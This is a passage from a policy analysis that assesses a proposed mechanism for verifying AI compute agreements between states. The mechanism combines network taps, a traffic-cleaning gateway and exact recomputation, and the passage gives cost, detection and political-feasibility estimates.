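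Prizes have limits too. ZPrize, a series of competitions to speed up zero-knowledge proofs, paid out more than $4 million, and its best category achieved a 150-fold improvement. Baker and colleagues calculated a 500,000-fold overhead for proving a model's output. Another 150-fold gain would still leave an overhead of about 3,300-fold.

The institute recommends only measures it thinks meet five criteria. They should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should be cheap, or clearly useful, even if the feared risks prove unlikely. They should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is likely to be misused. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the same team (Fist, Khan and colleagues) admits it isn't certain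 that the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides. Research is easier to defend under that uncertainty, because it gives governments an option without committing them to use it.

AI Frontiers objects that governments could start inspections without new technology but lack the political will. The Institute for Progress agrees that states could probably verify an agreement today, but expects this to require intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers. Harack and colleagues argue that research now can reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements, which would make those agreements easier to accept. Unfinished research is still a poor reason to delay talks.

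Koonin doubts that any treaty could verify AI development, because the work has no distinctive physical signature and states abandon limits that reduce their power. He would rather fund interpretability research, which tries to explain what a model has learned and how it will behave. His claim about signatures is too strong for the largest training runs, since satellites can find sites above about 10 megawatts. But his objection about power would remain even with better equipment. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, likewise argues that a shared danger doesn't settle which country keeps the technological lead. The institute's package includes tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, and these controls may make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

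These objections make the research less valuable, but it may still be a good investment. If they lowered the chance of acceptance from 0.4 to 0.05, the overall probability of the chain would fall to 1 per cent. The $10 million project would then be worthwhile only if a working mechanism were worth at least about $3.8 billion. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might still fund the project.

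The institute acknowledges that foreign governments may distrust tools that the US government helped to build, but it thinks speed probably matters more. It also acknowledges that contest teams would be much weaker attackers than states, and that some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allowed reinforcement learning only if it was meant to make a model better aligned with human intentions.

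Money and politics are further obstacles. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the US testing agency's budget at $15 million a year, while the institute recommends at least $84 million. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Trump opposes slowing AI development, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Some of the research could go ahead without a new law, because the National Science Foundation has already allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to a programme that could support it, and philanthropists could pay for the prizes.

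### Reporting the result

The final report should list the four ratings separately, with the result of the chain underneath. Each rating needs a range, its conditions, the main evidence and the findings that would change it. The table does this for whole-lab inspection, using the figures from the earlier example and illustrative ranges.

| Question | Rating (range) | Conditions | Main evidence | What would change it |
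|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | 0.95 (0.9–1) | Companies keep full logs | AI companies already record jobs and messages | Logs prove incomplete or easy to alter |
| Political feasibility | 0.1 (0.02–0.3) | Both countries give equal access | Neither government has publicly offered it | An AI accident, or a trial in both countries |
| Effectiveness | 0.7 (0.4–0.85) | Other mechanisms search for secret sites | Arms inspections are a precedent, but nobody has tested this version | A red team hides a training run from inspectors |
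| Durability | 0.8 (0.6–0.9) | Inspectors keep their access | Inspectors can adapt, but past inspections often ended early | Either country suspends visits |

The chain gives 5 per cent. It would give 0.4 per cent if every rating were at the bottom of its range and 23 per cent if every rating were at the top. A reader who thinks the chance of acceptance is 0.3 can change that entry and get 16 per cent. The original entries could justify a trial at a volunteer company in each country, but not a government stopping its own AI programme. The report should also give its date and the decision it is meant to inform.

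## A full assessment of network taps with recomputation

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data that passes through a cable. Recomputation reruns a sample of declared work to check whether it gives the recorded result. Together they could support the claim that a declared cluster ran only its declared work. Nobody has built the whole mechanism, so an assessor has to work from designs, tests of single components and one unfinished pilot.

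### The specification sheet

The cluster has 100,000 H100s, and its owner declares that the chips only run finished models for customers. The violation is a hidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days. At the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second per chip, the run would use 32 per cent of the cluster. Runs of 10²⁵ FLOP (3.2 per cent) and 10²⁴ FLOP (0.32 per cent) show how the result depends on the limit. The adversary is an OC5 state that owns the building and has its companies' help.

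The claim covers subgoals 1.A and 2.A. Other mechanisms have to check whether the declared work obeys the rule (1.B) and whether secret clusters exist (2.B). The four minimums are the same as in the previous section: installation by January 2029, consent from everyone whose help is needed, an 80 per cent chance of detection within two weeks with less than one false accusation in ten years, and the same performance three years later.

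### From a cable to a verdict

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by MIRI's Naci Cankaya, separates collecting evidence from examining it:

1. A customer's request enters the cluster and the reply leaves. The same cable carries file transfers, administrators' logins and everything else.
2. The tap divides this traffic into groups of packets and turns each group into a hash, without interpreting the contents.
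3. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two. The prover and the verifier receive identical copies and record when they arrive.
4. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent the correct ones.
5. The prover stores the traffic, along with a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which job.
6. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The prover must put the matching traffic, and the details needed to repeat the work, into an isolated facility inside its own data center.
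7. Computers in the facility check the traffic against the hashes, run the job again and compare the results.
8. Only a verdict leaves the facility.

If the prover cannot produce traffic that matches the hashes, it fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the repeated job gives a different result, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate.

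The facility would hold at least three small clusters of computers from different supply chains, with the prover, the verifier and a third party each trusting a different one. All the clusters would receive the same data, and no verdict would leave the facility unless their results match. Each party could also use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. A simple, secure processor would send such a chip the job's inputs but withhold the prover's claimed result, so that a compromised chip couldn't just copy it.

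### A gateway with no shared processor

Even on a tapped cable, a cheat could hide messages in packet header fields that the sender can fill in freely. The Oxford paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that overwrites these fields with random numbers, sends packets on a fixed schedule and hashes their contents.

If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side can control the result. For example, if the prover's number is 0110 and the verifier's is 1010, the device writes a 1 where the digits differ and a 0 where they match, which gives 1100.

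Passive optical splitters let each side watch the other's processors. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibres, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. A splitter contains no software, so the parties can trust it more easily than a chip.

The gateway paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a year of outgoing traffic would take up at most about 1,260 petabytes. Hard disks to store that much data would cost €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data center.

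Taps on the outer cables are cheap because those cables carry much less traffic than the links between chips. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the materials for a data center of 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times heavier than expected. That is about 0.01 per cent of the cost of xAI's Colossus 1. The estimate excludes the isolated facility, guards and shielding, which may cost far more.

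### Why the same work can give different numbers

A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

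AI chips split long sums into blocks and work on many blocks at once. The split depends on the chip model, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) reports that the matrix hardware in these chips does not follow IEEE 754, the usual standard for computer arithmetic, so two generations of GPU can give different results for the same multiplication.

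These differences are mostly repeatable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran models on unmodified software and got identical results as long as the conditions stayed the same, even on different cards of the same model. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, because the software added their partial results in the order they arrived, which changes from run to run. One of these models became repeatable when Cankaya switched to a different routine.

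A verifier can allow for rounding by tolerating small differences and testing whether the output plausibly came from the declared model. Amodo's pilot does this with a method called DiFR. But a cheating prover can hide data in the differences the verifier tolerates. The gateway paper estimates the leak at about 0.1 bits per token under a tolerant check. If each of the 100,000 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, the cluster could leak 20 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under five days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the prover controls all the outputs.

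The alternative is to reproduce the rounding exactly. The prover records the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya built an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and uses such details to predict the results of four types of Nvidia chip. In the hardest part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values.

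Other researchers have made progress on the same problem. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces matrix multiplications from two generations of Nvidia chips bit for bit. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) combines reconstruction of this bit-level behaviour with enforcement by the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip.

Exact reproduction could also expose hidden work. If a prover slipped extra requests into a batch, the larger batch would often change the rounding in the declared ones. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size did not affect how the software processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software, such as DeepSeek-V4's, gives the same result at every batch size, which removes this clue. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose results depend on batch size.

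The emulator has been shown to work only for inference, on Nvidia chips and with a model that uses all its weights for every token. Most frontier models use only some of their weights for each token, though Cankaya expects the method to extend to them. Training is harder, because its software more often adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Developers can replace those routines with repeatable ones, and some already do.

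### Designed, built and attacked

| Part | Designed | Built | Attacked for this use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps that hash traffic | In detail | Stock exchanges use similar devices to record trades | No public test |
| Gateway that cleans traffic | In detail | A slow software simulation, and an earlier device that relies on one trusted party | No public test |
| Exact recomputation | For inference | An emulator for one small model | No public test |
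| Isolated facility | In outline | No | No |
| Defences against radio and power-line leaks | In outline | Shielded rooms exist, but not for mass installation | No public test |
| Whole system | As a working draft | Amodo is building a pilot with taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s | No |

The gateway simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at a data center's edge typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Researchers have built traffic-cleaning devices that handle 100-gigabit links, but those devices only work as intended if one party can be trusted, so engineers still have to adapt them for use between two rivals.

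Amodo has not published results from its pilot. A positive result would show that taps and recomputation work together on a real rack, but it would not test the isolated facility against a state adversary.

Much of the case for the design also comes from one person. Cankaya wrote the system overview, the cost estimate for taps and the emulator paper, and is the first author of the gateway paper, so they should not count as four independent opinions. Khattak and Mikaitis's work and *Hawkeye* are better evidence that outsiders can model the arithmetic, but neither tests the rest of the mechanism.

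The taps fit the arms control estimate of one to three years, but the isolated facility is closer to warhead authentication, the slowest of the earlier cases. The facility avoids one obstacle because no single processor has to be trusted by both sides, but its computers are much more complicated than a radiation detector. The assessor estimates a 0.4 chance of installation at every declared site by January 2029, with a range of 0.2 to 0.65.

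### What sampling would catch

The overview assumes that 200,000 GPUs handle about 17 billion requests a day, so this cluster would handle about 8.5 billion. Suppose the verifier checks 300 of them, or one in 28 million, and chooses them by chip time as described earlier.

A prover that trains a model while claiming to serve customers has to invent records for work it never did. It cannot know the exact results of that work without doing it, so recomputation should expose the invented records. The table applies the earlier sampling formula and assumes that every false record that is checked fails, and that 0.1 per cent of honest records fail because of a fault. The 0.1 per cent is the assessor's guess, since nobody has measured the rate.

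| Hidden run over 90 days | Share of records that are false | At least 1 failed check in a day | At least 5 failed checks in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26% | 0.002% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.32% | 72% | 1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2% | More than 99.9% | 97% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

A verifier that made an accusation after every failed check would accuse an honest prover about twice a week. If it waited for five failures in a day, it would accuse an honest prover less than once a century and would still probably catch the run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the first day. For the smallest run, it could count failures over 30 days and act if there were 25 or more. It would then have about a 99 per cent chance of detecting the run, but too late for the two-week minimum.

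These figures assume that honest failures are independent. A faulty software update could make hundreds of records fail at once, so the verifier would still need to investigate before accusing anyone. Rerunning a check can reveal an error made in the isolated facility, but it cannot repair an error from the original job, such as a cosmic ray changing a stored number.

The checks need little computing power. For requests of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, Cankaya's method implies that 300 checks a day would take 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Three large server processors could do this even if emulation required ten times as much computation, an allowance Cankaya describes as a minimum.

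The prover has at least two ways to reduce the number of false records. It could answer repeated questions from a store of old replies while claiming that the chips had worked on them, so the verifier should look for duplicates. It could also run the declared jobs with secretly improved software and use the time it saves. Improvements that change the order of additions would alter the rounding and fail an exact check, but others might pass.

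### Work that leaves no trace

A prover whose chips have spare time could train a model undetected without falsifying records. It could bring in training text as an ordinary file or generate it inside the cluster, train between customers' requests, and keep the finished weights inside the cluster. The outer taps would record only genuine traffic, so sampling would find nothing.

Compute accounting would have to cover this gap. If it left 5 per cent of the chips' time unexplained, as in the earlier example, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would stand out but the run of 10²⁵ FLOP could stay hidden. Recomputation would help, because it shows how much work the declared jobs involved. But the overview refers to as yet unpublished work on accounting, and the 5 per cent figure is the assessor's assumption.

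Taps on the links between chips could sample the gradients that a large training run has to exchange. Cankaya estimates that they would add 0.2 to 1.5 per cent to the cost of the data center, depending on where engineers put them. Taps between groups of chips would miss any traffic that stays inside a group. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its AI chips in one group. Even if each chip did only as much as an H100, the group could perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days without sending traffic through one of these taps.

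The gateway could still make it hard to get the finished model out. Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits a second might escape through a well-defended gateway, though nobody has tested this figure. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 2,500 years to leave. But the answer to a research question, such as which of two training methods works better, can fit in a single bit. A prover could also use the secret model inside the cluster and send out only short results.

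The gateway has to be the only way for data to leave. Guards or cameras must watch for anyone carrying a disk, and sensors must detect radio or sound signals. The overview also suggests memory wipes like the one Amodo tested, although these would interrupt normal work.

None of this would reveal a data center the prover never declared. Inside a declared cluster, the assessor estimates a 0.5 chance (range 0.2 to 0.75) that the accepted version meets the effectiveness minimum for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The main doubt is whether the verifier can account for idle chip time. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate falls to 0.2.

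### Who has to let in what

| Equipment | Controlled by | Has to be accepted by | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps on the outer cables | Verifier | Prover | The taps send out secrets |
| Relay that forwards the hashes | Prover | Verifier | The relay changes or drops hashes |
| Computers in the isolated facility | Prover, verifier and third party, one cluster each | All three | One leaks data or blocks a verdict |
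| Cameras and radio sensors | Verifier | Prover | They record more than agreed |

The relay turns the hashes into electrical signals and sends them again, which removes any signals hidden in the timing or colour of the light. A splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's equipment, so the verifier can check that nothing changed.

Hashes can reveal secrets if each one covers too little text. If every hash covered one token in a predictable format, the verifier could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and use them to identify each token. The gateway paper estimates that an attacker with one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this and leave fewer hashes to store.

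The isolated facility is the hardest part to accept, because the verifier's computers there would process customers' data and model weights. According to the overview, even a leak of a few bits could matter. A malicious computer could send one bit by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the parties would need to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

No party would fully control the facility. The prover would own the building, each party would control its own computers, and both the prover and the verifier would have to sign any new inspection software. The prover's computers could block an unfavourable verdict by returning a different one, but the mismatch would trigger an investigation. The prover could therefore delay an accusation but could not produce a clean result on its own.

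Cankaya wants the same system to check many kinds of rules, including rules about what customers use a model for. This flexibility would make the system useful for longer, but a government might fear that the verifier would later demand searches of old records for other purposes. A version that only reports whether declared work matches its records would be easier to accept. Customers and privacy regulators may still object to storing a year of conversations.

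Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to admit equipment like this. But the design answers part of China's objection to American location checks, since each side could use its own processors and the taps could not shut down a chip. The assessor estimates acceptance at 0.25, with a range of 0.05 to 0.5, assuming that the mechanism works, that both countries install it and that both see uncontrolled AI as a greater danger than a rival's temporary lead.

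### Faster links, bigger racks and larger models

Faster links between chips barely affect the outer taps. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 GPUs sends less than one gigabit a second outside, because most of what it sends is text. Link speed is a much harder problem for taps inside the data center. Nvidia's design for clusters of its B300 systems uses 800-gigabit links, and Amodo is still studying whether splitters leave enough light for receivers at such speeds.

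New chip layouts are a greater threat. Server maker ASUS describes an Nvidia Vera Rubin rack that connects 72 GPUs. Such racks use copper for their internal links, and an optical splitter cannot copy an electrical signal. Cankaya thinks tapping copper would need help from chip or equipment makers and at least a year of work before manufacturing. If each GPU did ten times as much computation as an H100 (the assessor's assumption), one rack could perform 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days without using an optical link. A future rack with 576 such GPUs could perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

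Each new type of chip also needs a new model of its arithmetic. Researchers have already studied some AMD chips as well as Nvidia's, but a treaty with China would probably have to cover Huawei's too. If future chips keep their encryption keys secret even from the owner, the prover may be unable to supply readable records.

Larger models require more computation per check, but the total stays manageable because only a sample is checked. If a model used ten times as many weights for each token, the 300 daily checks would need about 30 server processors instead of three. Monitoring large training runs would be harder, because the taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or handle the heavy traffic inside it.

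Algorithmic progress affects the gap in accounting most. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, or 1.2 per cent of this cluster's compute. If it falls sixfold a year, the share will be 0.15 per cent. The verifier could increase its sampling to match, but it would also have to account for more than 98 per cent of the chips' time. The assessor therefore estimates durability at 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.6.

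### The completed form

The ratings below are the assessor's estimates as of late 2026. Each assumes that the mechanism has met the minimums above it.

| Question | Rating (range) | Conditions | Main evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | 0.4 (0.2–0.65) | Both governments fund the work from early 2027 | Taps and exact recomputation exist in part, but nobody has built the isolated facility | A complete prototype, or a part that cannot be secured |
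| Political feasibility | 0.25 (0.05–0.5) | Equal access, and only a verdict leaves the facility | Each side can use its own processors, but neither has offered access | A joint trial, or a leak during testing |
| Effectiveness | 0.5 (0.2–0.75) | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in declared clusters, with good physical security | Sampling finds false records, but idle chip time is a gap | A red team hides a run, or fails to |
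| Durability | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | Accounting improves and chip makers cooperate | Outer taps cope with growth, but copper racks hide more work | Faster algorithmic progress, or a practical copper tap |

The chain gives a 1.5 per cent chance of success, or 0.02 per cent if every rating is at the bottom of its range and 15 per cent if every rating is at the top. This result applies only to declared clusters, so the regime would still need a way to find secret ones.

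This assessment supports more research and a pilot limited to inference on a volunteer's cluster. A $10 million programme that raised technical feasibility from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise the overall probability of the chain by 0.75 percentage points, which would justify its cost if a working mechanism were worth more than about $1.3 billion. Negotiators could name the mechanism in an agreement as a future option, but they should not require its use yet, and no government should rely on it for security.

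The test most likely to change the assessment is an attack by an independent red team on a rack with taps and recomputation, such as Amodo's. The earlier test plan, with 12 weeks of attacks and 30 trials of the best method, would suit this rack too, but the team would also have to get a useful result out of the rack. If the team found a cheap method that usually worked, the assessor might lower technical feasibility to 0.25 and effectiveness to 0.2, which would reduce the chain to about 0.4 per cent. If the system caught all 30 attempts with few false alarms, ratings of 0.55 and 0.7 would raise the chain to about 3 per cent. Talks with officials could move the result by a similar amount, but governments are unlikely to give a firm answer before anyone has tried to defeat the equipment.
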